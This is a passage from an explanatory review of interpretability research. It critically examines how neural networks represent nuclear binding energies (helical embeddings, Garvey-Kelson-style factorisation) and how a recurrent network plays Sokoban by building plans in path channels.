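The embeddings form a ring when PC1 is plotted against PC2 instead. Adding PC0 as the third axis turns the ring into a helix that rises as the number of protons or neutrons increases.

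Kitouni and colleagues explain the helical shape by where the most stable nuclei lie. With 30 neutrons, for example, the SEMF gives 8.73 MeV per nucleon for 22 protons, 8.82 for 24, 8.72 for 28 and 8.55 for 30. The values for each neutron number form an arc, whose peak moves to higher Z as neutrons are added. The proton embeddings therefore have to form a continuous strip, so that the network's prediction can rise and fall smoothly around the peak wherever it is. A helix, which Kitouni and colleagues describe as stacked circles, provides such a strip in very little space.

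They tested the idea by fitting an equation to the helix and then changing one part of it at a time:

r(t) = R[cos(2πft + φ) u + sin(2πft + φ) v] + P a t + r₀

Here *R* is the radius, *f* the frequency, φ the starting angle and *P* the length along the axis (unrelated to the shell term's P). The unit vector *a* points along the axis, *u* and *v* point across it, and *r*₀ is the origin. For the clearest pictures, they used a network trained on the SEMF's output instead of measurements, because its helix was cleaner. They also included only nuclei with 25–80 protons and 40–120 neutrons so that a single radius would fit. They made the same changes in a network trained on real data.

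- Stretching the helix along its axis by 20% raised the predicted energy per nucleon by a roughly constant amount, as a larger volume coefficient would. Shortening it had the opposite effect.
- Widening it by 50% made the arcs sharper, and narrowing it made them flatter. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the radius sets the strength of the asymmetry term.
- Doubling the frequency produced a repeating series of arcs. They found no term that this corresponds to.

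These experiments are the best evidence in the paper. They show that the helix affects the predictions and that its length and width affect them in different, sensible ways. They do not support Kitouni and colleagues' claim that the helix presents "a complete description" of the SEMF. Nothing in the account corresponds to the surface or Coulomb terms, which for iron-56 are 262 and 123 MeV, compared with 7 MeV for the asymmetry term.

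The helix is also not necessary for good predictions. In an appendix, Kitouni and colleagues describe training a network without weight decay, a standard procedure that keeps shrinking a network's weights unless fitting the data requires larger ones. The neutron embeddings still formed a continuous curve but not a helix, and the error on test data was "somewhat comparable". Other random seeds gave much the same result. They argue that weight decay favours embeddings close to zero, and that points on a curve around zero can stay close to it while remaining well separated. That seems plausible. However, the main text lists helicity among the properties that networks share when they generalise well, and this network is a counterexample.

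The network trained on the SEMF also has a helix, even though the SEMF contains neither shells nor anything else that repeats, so the helix is not evidence of a hidden cycle in nuclear physics. In 2023, Kitouni and colleagues had described spirals in which each turn corresponded to one nuclear shell, with the four largest magic numbers at the peaks. Shells may affect the spacing of the turns in a network trained on real data, but they cannot be the general reason that turns appear. Two members of the team and a new co-author later derived the helix from the asymmetry term.

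### Order and parity

Kitouni and colleagues measured two further properties of the embeddings. The first, orderedness, is the share of neighbouring numbers that lie in the right order along PC0:

orderedness = (1/M) × (number of cases where PC0 of *i* is less than PC0 of *i* + 1)

where M is the number of embeddings. A random arrangement scores about 0.5, and a perfectly ordered one close to 1, or 0 if the axis happens to run backwards. The other is the parity ratio, which compares the average distance *d* between embeddings of opposite parity with the average distance between embeddings of the same parity:

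R_P = 2 d(even, odd) / (d(even, even) + d(odd, odd))

A value near 1 means parity makes no difference to where a number lies, while a larger value means the even and odd numbers have moved apart.

Kitouni et al. trained networks on 10% to 90% of the data, with three seeds at each of nine training-set sizes. All the networks fitted their training data to within tens of keV, but their errors on withheld nuclei varied widely. Networks with lower errors on withheld nuclei tended to have better-ordered embeddings and a clearer split between even and odd. Training error did not correlate with order, so the measure of order distinguishes networks that generalise from networks that have memorised.

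The comparison does not show whether ordered embeddings help a network to generalise, because the networks were trained on different amounts of data. More data should both reduce the error and make the embeddings more ordered. A fairer test would compare networks trained on the same data, or disrupt the order in a trained network and measure how much its predictions worsen.

The structure the networks learned clearly depended on their training targets. Kitouni and colleagues saw the helix only when binding energy was among the targets. The even-odd split was most pronounced in networks trained on separation energies, such as the energy needed to remove one neutron. Ordering appeared to some extent for many targets, but training on Z and N alone produced nothing of interest.

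The link between parity and separation energies makes sense. The SEMF gives binding energies of 493.4 MeV for iron-56 and 481.5 MeV for iron-55, so removing a neutron from iron-56 takes about 12 MeV. Pairing accounts for 1.5 MeV of that, which is 12% of the separation energy but only 0.3% of the binding energy. A network can therefore leave pairing out of its binding energy predictions for a long time with little added error. Something similar seems to hold for shells. Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2025), in *The DNA of nuclear models*, trained a simplified version of the network on binding energy alone and no longer saw shell structure in the embeddings, which they attributed to the missing separation energies.

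With half the data held out, training on all the targets together also gave a lower error on each target than training on that target alone. Such comparisons need care because some targets can be calculated from others. For example, the binding energy of iron-56 equals that of iron-55 plus the energy needed to remove the extra neutron (the separation energy), so a network trained on both values can get the answer by adding them. Kitouni and colleagues removed the neighbouring separation energies from the training data for this reason in the 2023 paper, but their description of the later comparison doesn't mention doing so.

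### Could principal component analysis have drawn the helix by itself?

Principal component analysis can find waves in data that contain none. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the position along the *k*-th component (counting from 1) at step *t* of *n* is proportional to

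cos(πkt/n)

and that component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Plot any two against each other and you get a smooth, looping Lissajous curve, although the walk had no pattern at all.

Data that merely vary smoothly have the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss work by the neuroscientist M. Shinn, who named these patterns "phantom oscillations" and showed that they arise when signals are smooth or slightly shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a small example in which many neurons produce the same bell-shaped response, each with a slightly different delay. A small delay changes the response by roughly the delay times the slope of the bell. The slope is positive on one side and negative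 on the other, so the differences in delay alone produce a wave-shaped component.

The embeddings of 1, 2, 3 and so on also form a path through a high-dimensional space. If neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings, we should expect waves whatever else the network has learned.

Kitouni and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. One is that a few components account for most of the network's performance. When they kept only the first *k* components of the embeddings or activations, set the rest to zero and passed the result through the remaining layers, the error came down with relatively few components. This shows that the leading components matter, but not that their wavy shape does. The first few components of a random walk also hold most of the variance, so a network that depended on such a path would work with those components alone too.

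Kitouni et al. also reply that the patterns in the plots are too varied to be phantom oscillations. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, with the slowest accounting for the most variance, whereas the nuclear embeddings show other patterns, including the even-odd split. This argument is convincing for the even-odd split, because smoothness cannot produce a coordinate that jumps back and forth with every added proton.

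The reply doesn't help with order. The first phantom wave, cos(πt/n), falls steadily from one end of the path to the other, so a smooth path would score almost perfectly on orderedness. High orderedness is therefore evidence of little more than that the network learned, starting from random embeddings, to treat neighbouring numbers alike.

The helix is an intermediate case. A true helix needs two components that share a frequency and are a quarter of a turn apart, and a random walk does not produce such a pair. Around the middle of a walk, though, the first component is nearly a straight line while the next two trace a loop, so a short stretch could pass for one turn of a helix. Kitouni and colleagues fitted their equation to the portion that looked most helical, which makes this harder to rule out by eye. Several even turns would be hard to explain this way. Their other experiments are better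 evidence, because the results would not follow if the helix existed only in the plot. Changing the helix's radius and length changed the predictions in distinct ways, and the helix disappeared when binding energy was not a training target.

### Known physics near the output

Kitouni and colleagues also examined the penultimate layer, the last set of activations before the output. The network's final step only multiplies these activations by fixed weights and adds them up, so each principal component makes a definite contribution to the predicted energy, which one can plot for every nucleus.

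Some of the principal components resemble known terms from nuclear physics. PC0 rises with both Z and N, like the volume term. PC6 is much smaller and alternates between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. PC4 has a staircase pattern that no SEMF term predicts, but it closely resembles the shell correction.

To match components with terms, they evaluated each physics term for every nucleus and compared the resulting list of values, *y*, with the component's list, *x*, by cosine similarity:

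sim(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. It is a weak test for the smooth terms because the volume term (proportional to A) and the surface term (proportional to A^(2/3)) are so similar. If mass numbers are spread evenly from 1 to 250, their cosine similarity is 0.99, whether or not the averages are subtracted first. A component that matches one will therefore match the other nearly as well. Principal components must also be at right angles, so this kind of analysis could not return volume and surface as separate components, even if the network computed them separately. PC0 is probably best described as the general upward trend in binding energy.

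The pairing and shell matches are more informative because smooth growth would not produce alternation or breaks at the magic numbers. But Kitouni and colleagues searched many components against about ten candidate terms and presented a few matches that they found "visually compelling". They did not estimate how good the best match would be by chance. The evidence supports the claim that the network learned corrections with the right general shape, but it doesn't settle whether the network calculates anything like P from distances to magic numbers or simply stores an adjustment for each value of Z and N.

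Kitouni and colleagues also did not trace how the layers between the embeddings and the penultimate layer turn a position on the helix into an energy. They changed the embeddings and watched the output, and they compared the late activations with theory. In their conclusion they nevertheless claim "a full description of the algorithms used by the model". They are more accurate in Appendix A, where they write that "the full picture is not completely clear yet." By the grades set out at the start, they reached Effect for the helix but not Steps.

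### A new formula, and a weak baseline

Finally, Kitouni and colleagues tried to turn the network's features into a formula that people could use. They applied symbolic regression, a search through many possible equations in which the better candidates are repeatedly altered and recombined. The search looked for functions of Z and N that reproduce the penultimate components. Two of these, PC0 and PC2, were enough to keep most of the prediction, and a linear fit to the binding energies then gave, in keV,

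E = 88,063 (0.09 − 10⁻⁶Z²) [A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] − 171,332 × 0.97^N + 95,815

For iron-56, the formula gives 487.3 MeV, which is 5 MeV too low. The sine depends on the balance between protons and neutrons, so it may capture part of the effect that the asymmetry term describes. But for a fixed number of protons, it repeats every 48 neutrons, which no term in the SEMF does. Kitouni and colleagues concede that the formula is harder to interpret than the SEMF.

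They present it as more accurate than the SEMF, with an RMS error of around 4,600 keV against 8,000 keV on the same data. That is a surprisingly high error for the SEMF. Richardson and colleagues got about 3,000 keV when they fitted it to 2,325 well-measured nuclei with at least 12 protons and 12 neutrons, and the 2023 paper gave the same figure. Royer and Gautier got 2,920 keV from a version with no pairing or shell terms, though it had an extra coefficient for the surface.

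The gap is more likely to come from Kitouni and colleagues using coefficients that had not been fitted to their dataset than from the different sets of nuclei used in these fits. Changing the volume coefficient by just 0.05 MeV shifts the prediction for lead-208 by more than 10 MeV. The SEMF is known to do badly on the lightest nuclei, but that can hardly account for the gap. Even if the comparison had included all 3,363 nuclei, the 1,038 that Richardson and colleagues left out would need an RMS error of about 14 MeV to raise the overall error from 3,000 to 8,000 keV, and with fewer extra nuclei the figure would have to be higher still. By comparison, Royer and Gautier's coefficients miss helium-4, a very light nucleus, by about 6 MeV.

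The new formula is therefore probably less accurate than a freshly fitted SEMF, even though it has ten numerical constants to the SEMF's five. The same appendix has a more convincing comparison, in which Kitouni and colleagues ran symbolic regression directly on the binding energies, without the network's features, and got considerably worse results for the same number of free parameters. The network does seem to have divided the problem into pieces that are easier to write as equations. But the formula's error is about 35 times the 130 keV that the team reported for its networks, so it lacks almost everything that made them more accurate than the liquid-drop model.

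## Did later work explain the nuclear helix and learn any physics from it?

Kitouni and colleagues did not derive the shape of the helix, and they left most of their network's advantage over the liquid-drop model unexplained. In 2025, Richardson and colleagues took up both problems with their simplified network, which predicts only binding energy. It looks up one embedding of 1,024 numbers for Z and another for N, joins them end to end, and passes them through a few ordinary layers without attention.

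Training minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the squares of all embedding entries and weights)

The second part, the regularisation term, has the effect of the weight decay described in the previous section, and λ sets its strength.

### Why there are two helices

The largest part of the binding energy is the volume term, a_V A, where A = Z + N. The network can compute this term by placing each proton number at βZ along one direction and each neutron number at βN along another, then adding the two and multiplying by a_V/β in the later layers. Shrinking β makes the embeddings smaller but the later weights larger.

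Suppose Z and N run only from 1 to 3, a_V is 16, and a single later weight *w* does the multiplying, so βw = 16. The squares of 1, 2 and 3 sum to 14 for protons and 14 for neutrons, so the penalty is proportional to 28β² + w². This expression equals 284 at β = 1, 176 at β = 2 and 464 at β = 4, with a minimum of about 169 near β = 1.7. The embeddings therefore stay compact without collapsing to zero. When Richardson and colleagues froze the later layers and stretched the first component, the volume energy grew in proportion, as this account implies.

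The next most important term is the asymmetry term, −a_A(N − Z)²/A. Its numerator stays the same if Z and N both go up by one, so the network can reuse one arrangement all the way along the first component. A circle provides such an arrangement. Say that each extra proton turns the proton embedding by 12° and each extra neutron turns the neutron embedding by 12° the other way. (The two sets of embeddings have separate axes with arbitrary signs, so the opposite directions are only a convention.) Write Z₂ and Z₃ for a proton number's coordinates on the second and third components, counting from one, and N₂ and N₃ for a neutron number's. Richardson and colleagues combine them as

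ξ = (Z₂N₂ − Z₃N₃, Z₂N₃ + Z₃N₂)

These are the identities from the clock algorithm, and they add the two angles. Five protons sit at 60° and seven neutrons at −84°, with coordinates (0.50, 0.87) and (0.10, −0.99). The formula gives ξ = (0.91, −0.41), which lies at −24°. Ten protons and twelve neutrons sit at 120° and −144°, which also add up to −24°, because the result depends only on Z − N.

One way to get the square from here is to approximate 1 − cos θ as θ²/2, which is accurate for small angles. At 12° (0.209 radians) per nucleon, a difference of 2 gives 2(1 − cos 24°)/0.209², or about 3.9 instead of 4. A difference of 6 gives about 31 instead of 36, so later layers would have to correct the error. The pitch of the helix also makes sense, because in the ideal case one full turn takes about as many steps as an element has isotopes (nuclei with the same Z and different N), which keeps isotopes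 of one element from sharing an angle.

Since the network has no attention, it cannot multiply coordinates directly. Richardson and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues' derivation for the pizza algorithm, which gets the same result from sums and ReLUs. The derivation proves that such a network could compute ξ, but nobody has traced the computation through the trained layers.

The support comes from two experiments. In the first, rescaling the radius of the helices while the later layers stayed frozen rescaled the asymmetry term in proportion, which makes the earlier study's suggestion about the radius more precise. In the second, the researchers trained a network on simulated nuclei whose energies contained only the volume and asymmetry terms. They treated protons and neutrons alike and included the mirror image of every nucleus, with Z and N swapped. The network formed a nearly symmetrical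 double helix. The researchers drew lines joining each proton number to the neutron number of its most stable nucleus, and they compare these lines to the hydrogen bonds in DNA. The lines were parallel in this network but are skewed in the one trained on real data, because repulsion between protons means that large stable nuclei need extra neutrons, and because shells affect which nuclei are most stable.

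This control shows that the helix can form without shells or the Coulomb term. It fits the earlier result that a network trained without weight decay had no helix. The derivation is less convincing about why the network learns a helix rather than any alternative. It compares the helix with storing (Z − N)² separately for each nucleus, which is plainly inefficient. But the first component already represents Z and N along straight lines, so later layers could compute (Z − N)² from them without a circle. The derivation doesn't show that a helix is more efficient than that.

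### Corrections that split in two

Richardson and colleagues also examined the last layer before the output, whose components add up to the predicted energy. They fitted sums of components rather than matching each component to a physics term, which avoids the earlier difficulty that the volume and surface terms look nearly identical. The sum of the first two components closely follows the liquid-drop formula, apart from shell effects. The third component is roughly linear in Z − N and requires a Wigner term, a known correction for the extra binding of nuclei with nearly equal numbers of protons and neutrons.

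The remaining components have a simpler form. Their sum is close to

F(Z) + G(N)

with one adjustment for each proton number and another for each neutron number, and a fit of this kind misses by only about 100 keV. A paper by Garvey, Jaffe and three others had described such a split in 1969. Physicists explain it by giving protons and neutrons separate ladders of energy levels. Within a small region of the nuclear chart the levels barely move, so the energy is approximately the sum over the filled proton levels plus the sum over the filled neutron levels. Richardson and colleagues call this Jaffe factorisation, although the two parts are added, not multiplied.

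The same picture lies behind the Garvey-Kelson relations, which combine the energies of six nearby nuclei so that they nearly cancel. Around iron-56, one of them is

chromium-56 − manganese-57 − chromium-55 + manganese-55 + iron-57 − iron-56 ≈ 0

The proton numbers 24, 25 and 26 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and the neutron numbers 30, 31 and 32 do too, so any function of the form F(Z) + G(N) cancels exactly. Any function of A alone also cancels, because the mass numbers 55, 56 and 57 each appear once with each sign. The relation is therefore weaker than the split, and it can hold even when the energy includes a term that mixes Z and N.

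It may also contain less nuclear physics than its origin suggests. *The Smoothness of Physical Observables* (Piekarewicz, Centelles and colleagues, 2009) showed that the six-nucleus combinations equal third-order mixed derivatives of the energy, plus smaller terms. Any quantity that varies slowly enough will satisfy the Garvey-Kelson relations, as nuclear radii do. Success with these relations is therefore poor evidence for separate proton and neutron levels.

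The network's design raises a similar doubt. It has a separate learned vector for every proton number and every neutron number, so the easiest correction for it to store is a separate adjustment for each. The earlier study left open whether such networks calculate a shell correction from distances to magic numbers or simply store adjustments. The separable components favour stored adjustments, at least in this simpler network, because the shell term P that Kitouni and colleagues used doesn't split into a function of Z plus a function of N. Testing whether the split is also a property of the nuclei requires looking for it without the network.

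### The plus and the cross

Richardson and colleagues did this with WS4, a physics model from 2014 that combines a refined liquid-drop formula with a simplified quantum calculation. Its RMS error is 279 keV on the 2,325 well-measured nuclei they used. They corrected WS4's prediction for a nucleus using the model's average error on neighbouring nuclei, leaving out the target nucleus's own measurement.

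If the split is real, some neighbours should be more useful than others for estimating a nucleus's correction. On a chart with Z on one axis and N on the other, the four nuclei directly adjacent to the target form a plus, and each shares either its Z or its N. The four at the corners form a cross and share neither. Suppose WS4 needs a correction of 0.5 MeV for the target's proton number and 0.2 MeV for its neutron number, but 0.1 MeV for the proton numbers on either side and nothing for the neutron numbers on either side. The target then needs 0.7 MeV in total. The nuclei in the plus need 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 MeV, which average 0.4, and each nucleus in the cross needs 0.1. The plus average therefore misses the target's correction by 0.3 MeV, and the cross average misses it by 0.6 MeV.

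| Neighbours used to correct WS4 | Number of neighbours | RMS error (keV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 279 |
| All adjacent | 8 | 207 |
| Plus, one step away | 4 | 175 |
| Cross, one step in both Z and N | 4 | 277 |
| Plus, two steps away | 4 | 186 |
| Plus, one and two steps away | 8 | 160 |
| One or two steps in both Z and N | 16 | 242 |

The cross is almost useless. It might do worse than the adjacent plus because its nuclei are further from the target. For any smooth pattern of errors, the cross should miss by about twice as much. But the nuclei in the plus two steps away are further still, and they reduce the error to 186 keV, which distance can't explain. Part of that plus's advantage may come from pairing, because its nuclei match the target in whether Z and N are odd or even. Even so, sharing a proton or neutron number clearly matters more than being close, and this result doesn't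 depend on a neural network.

A refined version uses up to 24 neighbours. It fits one correction for each nearby proton number and one for each nearby neutron number, then adds the two that apply to the target. This lowers the error to 115 keV, compared with 130 keV for the team's earlier network on the same nuclei. The network's main advantage over physics models therefore seems to have come from a pattern that a short calculation can use directly.

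However, the pattern does not replace the physics model. Richardson and colleagues also built their own formula from liquid-drop terms, a few corrections and 249 constants, one for each value of Z and each value of N. Its error is 370 keV, larger than WS4's, although WS4 has only 19 fitted parameters. Local corrections from neighbouring nuclei reduce the error to about 180 keV.

Their abstract describes the result as based on "physics deduced by AI", which overstates the network's role. They could see that the late components split in two, but their acknowledgements say that Jaffe himself pointed them to the 1969 factorisation. Nuclear physicists also still remembered the related mass relations, which *Combined Garvey Kelson Relations for Mass Determinations and Machine Learning* (Bentley, Fiorito and colleagues, 2026) describes as widely used to test, and sometimes train, machine-learning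 models. For nuclei with at least 20 of their 24 neighbours measured, correcting WS4 with Garvey-Kelson relations gives an error of 93 keV, against 94 keV for the new method. The gain is at the edge of the measured region. With ten or fewer measured neighbours, the new method's error is 207 keV, compared with 293 keV for the Garvey-Kelson correction and 391 keV for WS4 alone. This useful improvement came from looking inside the network and finding a neglected way to use an old idea.

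### Nuclei that nobody has measured

Physicists mostly want predictions for nuclei that no laboratory has made, including the neutron-rich ones that form briefly as stars produce heavy elements. A local correction needs the measured masses of neighbouring nuclei. Farther from the measured nuclei, it has to rely on its own earlier predictions, and the errors accumulate. *Determination of nuclear masses*, a 2003 review by Lunney, Pearson and Thibault, tested this with a Garvey-Kelson relation. Seven rounds of prediction reached 242 of 382 newly measured masses with an RMS error of 232 keV. Reaching 340 of them took 21 rounds, and the error rose to 717 keV. The review calls the physics in such local formulas "often minimal" and does not expect them to predict a new magic number.

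*How good are the Garvey-Kelson predictions of nuclear masses?* (2009) found the same pattern, with errors below those of the best mass models for the first three rounds and growing afterwards. It linked the growth to the residual interaction between neutrons and protons. A sum of separate proton and neutron parts omits that interaction, which works well among close neighbours but is probably one reason the predictions fail far away. Bentley and colleagues used an improved combination of the relations, and their predictions stayed close to those of other models for about ten neutrons beyond the measured nuclei. For hafnium, 35 neutrons beyond the measured nuclei, their predicted binding energy was about 10 MeV below the lowest of the five models they compared.

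The usual tests of machine-learning models reveal little about their accuracy at such distances. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Nuclear Physics with Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that withheld and newly measured nuclei generally lie close to the training data, which makes them easy to predict. In a harder test, researchers remove the outermost nuclei before training. One tree-based method that corrects WS4 reached an error of 160 keV on randomly withheld nuclei but did no better than WS4 on nuclei more than six steps from its training data.

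Richardson and colleagues argue that interpretable corrections make extrapolation more trustworthy. Physicists who know the form of a correction can tell when to distrust it. For example, an adjustment for neutron number 190 is meaningless if no measured nucleus has 190 neutrons. But knowing the form doesn't extend the range over which the correction can be trusted, and a low error among known nuclei cannot show that the levels stay the same in regions nobody has checked.

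### Building the split into a network

Researchers can also design a network around this structure instead of searching for it in a trained one. Zai, Cheng and Zhang (2026) did so in *Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling*. Their model, CoNN, adds the outputs of four branches. A smooth network supplies the general trend. Two lookup tables hold one number for each Z and one for each N, and their sum has exactly the form F(Z) + G(N). A coarse grid covers regional effects that depend on Z and N jointly, and a small network accounts for whether Z and N are odd or even.

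The design improves accuracy. On all 3,558 nuclei in the dataset, most of which the model trained on, CoNN's error is 269 keV, compared with 836 keV for a plain network with the same number of parameters. On 122 nuclei measured more recently, CoNN's error is 728 keV and the plain network's is 1,232 keV. WS4 still does better on newer measurements. He and colleagues report that its error is 356 keV on nuclei added between the same two data releases.

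Zai and colleagues gave CoNN no list of magic numbers, but its lookup tables developed kinks at the seven major ones they checked. The kinks kept the same sign in 348 of 350 checks across different settings and random seeds. Their size was less stable, with the average at 50 protons ranging from 1.88 to 3.51 MeV depending on the configuration. Odd-even alternation also appeared in the lookup tables, although another branch is meant to represent it.

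Training rewards only a correct total, so an effect can end up outside its intended branch. Richardson and colleagues' formula has the same ambiguity. Its volume term is the sum of a part for Z and a part for N, so the 249 constants could absorb it entirely, and the researchers added penalties to keep the physical coefficients near sensible values. In both models, the division into named parts depends partly on the researchers' choices, even when the total is accurate.

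Separate branches do make failures easier to diagnose. For bromine, with 35 protons, CoNN predicts that the energy needed to remove two neutrons falls from 2.23 MeV at 72 neutrons to −0.51 MeV at 74, rises to 1.01 MeV at 80, and turns negative again at 84. A negative value means the nucleus cannot hold those neutrons, so the model puts the limit of bromine's isotopes at too few neutrons. Zai and colleagues traced the sudden fall between 72 and 74 neutrons to two branches. The smooth network's contribution dropped by 1.84 MeV, and the grid's fell from 0.94 MeV to zero because it had no nearby nuclei to learn from.

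## How does a network that plays Sokoban build a plan?

The nuclear studies showed that certain shapes in the embeddings affect the predictions, but not how the later layers use those shapes. Researchers have traced more of the computation in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have found where it stores its future moves and many of the weights that put them there.

### The puzzle and the network

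A Sokoban player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a board of 10 × 10 squares, with walls around the edge.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, a convolutional and recurrent design called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The version that later researchers analysed, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer passes 32 channels on to its next run. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board, so the network's main memory is 96 of these grids. The layers update the channels with kernels, which are 3 × 3 grids of weights. A kernel computes a square's new value from the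 old values on that square and its eight neighbours.

The network learns by trial and error. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run in which the network loses 0.1 points for each move, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for finishing the level. Training makes the network more likely to choose moves that lead to more points. Nobody gives it the rules of the game, a simulator for trying out moves, or a search procedure.

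After a billion moves of practice, Guez and colleagues' DRC network solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 84% for a design with a built-in simulator. It also solved more levels if the player had to stand still for a few steps first, as one would expect if the network was planning. But Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, and a network that had learned many rules of thumb might behave the same way.

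### A map of future moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan inside a DRC(3,3) they had trained. They used linear probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction in which a box would next leave that square, if any, and the direction from which the player would next arrive. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the raw board. Probes that predicted the player's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares on the board rather than as a list of moves.

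The map became more accurate when the player stood still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. Bush and colleagues also changed the map by adding the probes' directions to the activations to favour a long route over a short one. They built 200 levels with both routes for the player and another 200 with both routes for a box to reach its target. With changes at the last layer, the player walked the long route in 98.8% of the first set and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of the second. Adding random directions of similar size produced the long route in 27.8% and 4.1%. This is good evidence at the Effect grade. Pictures of the changing map also suggested that paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, but Bush and colleagues saw this only in examples.

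Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that their probe could correctly read at least 90% of box pushes from the map 50 moves before they happened. They also noticed that the player sometimes "paces", walking in a small loop without touching a box, even though every step loses points. They proposed that pacing gives the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push it cannot undo.

Several results support this. Most loops begin in the first five moves of a level, and forcing the player to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers retrained the network so that standing still was penalized less, it stood still more often, and the total time spent on loops and waiting stayed about the same. The plan also improved faster during loops than at other times, but this is weaker evidence because plans were less accurate when loops began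 and so had more room to improve.

### Building a path on a small board

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels in the 2024 network already hold the map, so a probe doesn't need to combine many channels to read it. They inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty track the future pushes of boxes, ten track the player's future moves, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the player's next move, eight mark targets and sometimes boxes or the player, and 21 have no clear meaning.

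The board below simplifies one of their examples. It shows an open room of 5 × 5 squares with one box and one target. Each arrow stands for a high value in the channel for that direction. (Some real channels use large negative values instead, and many are shifted by a square or so relative to the board.)

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
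| Row 1 | | | | | |
| Row 2 | | box ↓ | | | |
| Row 3 | | ↓ | | | |
| Row 4 | | → | → | target | |
| Row 5 | | | | | |

The finished plan is to push the box down twice and then right twice. Pushing it right twice and then down twice would work equally well. The network builds the plan in five overlapping stages.

The network starts a plan with one set of kernels, which responds to the picture of the board. Around the box, these kernels raise the "down" channel on the box's square and the square just below it, and the "right" channel on the box's square and the square just to its right. Around the target, they raise the channels on squares from which a push would bring a box closer, such as "right" at row 4, column 3. The network now has short pieces of path at both the box and the target.

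**Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these pieces. Suppose a forward kernel for "down" has a weight of 0.8 on the square above and zero elsewhere. A value of 1 on the box's square then adds 0.8 to row 3, and the next pass adds 0.64 to row 4. A backward kernel for "right" carries the value at row 4, column 3 back to column 2. A turning kernel joins the two pieces by connecting their channels. "Down" at row 3 raises "right" at row 4, because a box pushed down from row 3 lands on row 4. Turning kernels have smaller weights than straight ones, so paths tend to turn only when they cannot continue straight. Together, the kernels encode where a box ends up after each kind of push, which is part of the rules that nobody gave the network.

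The forward kernel for "right" would extend the path past the target, but the kernels that read the board, together with the channels that mark targets, add negative values there to stop it. Walls get negative values too.

**Pruning.** If there is a wall at row 2, column 4, a box pushed right along row 2 would hit it. The "right" channel is negative at the wall, and the backward kernel carries that negative value to column 3 and then to column 2, which weakens the push to the right from the box's square. The kernels that extend good paths therefore also erase bad ones, so the network can back out of a dead end.

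**Competing.** Without that wall, both routes are open, and "down" and "right" both have high values on the box's square. Kernels between the channels make each direction reinforce itself and suppress the others. If each update sets a direction's value to 1.5 times its old value minus half the other's, then 0.6 for "down" and 0.5 for "right" become 0.95 and 0.15 after three updates. In the real example, "down" won because its kernel reinforced it slightly more strongly. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

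If two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions at different times, this competition would let the first box's direction suppress the second's. The network stores the second direction in separate channels for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, which are not part of the competition. Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the second direction moves into a short-term channel.

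The network then converts the plan for the box into a move for the player. A player has to stand above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies "down" from the box channels to the player channels, shifted up by one square. The player channels extend paths to reach that position. Four other channels pick out the next move at the player's current square, and another four spread it across the whole board, where the output layers read it.

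Each kernel can extend a path by only one square at a time, so long paths take several passes. This is presumably why standing still helps, and why pacing is worth the lost points.

### Testing the account

In the first test, an ablation, Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of chosen channels to zero before each move and let the network recompute them from the current board. Zeroing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while zeroing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Since zeroing more channels should do more damage, they also zeroed 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

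The comparison shows that the path channels carry most of the information that the network must keep from one move to the next. The other 37 channels still matter, because they include the ones for the player's next move. The network can recompute these each time, but it could not act without them.

For the second test, they edited channels on 10,000 moves to make the player take a different action from the one the network was about to choose. The table shows how often this worked, with the best results of the 2024 probes for comparison.

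| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Next move, across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves (2024) | 82.5% |
| Probe for player moves (2024) | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels sit just before the output and hold little except the chosen move. The 86.3% for box channels is better evidence that the network uses its map to choose moves. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the representation found by probes only predicts moves, whereas path channels cause them. The gap between the scores for probes and path channels is large for player moves, but for box moves it is about four percentage points and the margins of error overlap. The player channels score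 lower partly because the test included moves that push a box, which those channels don't affect.

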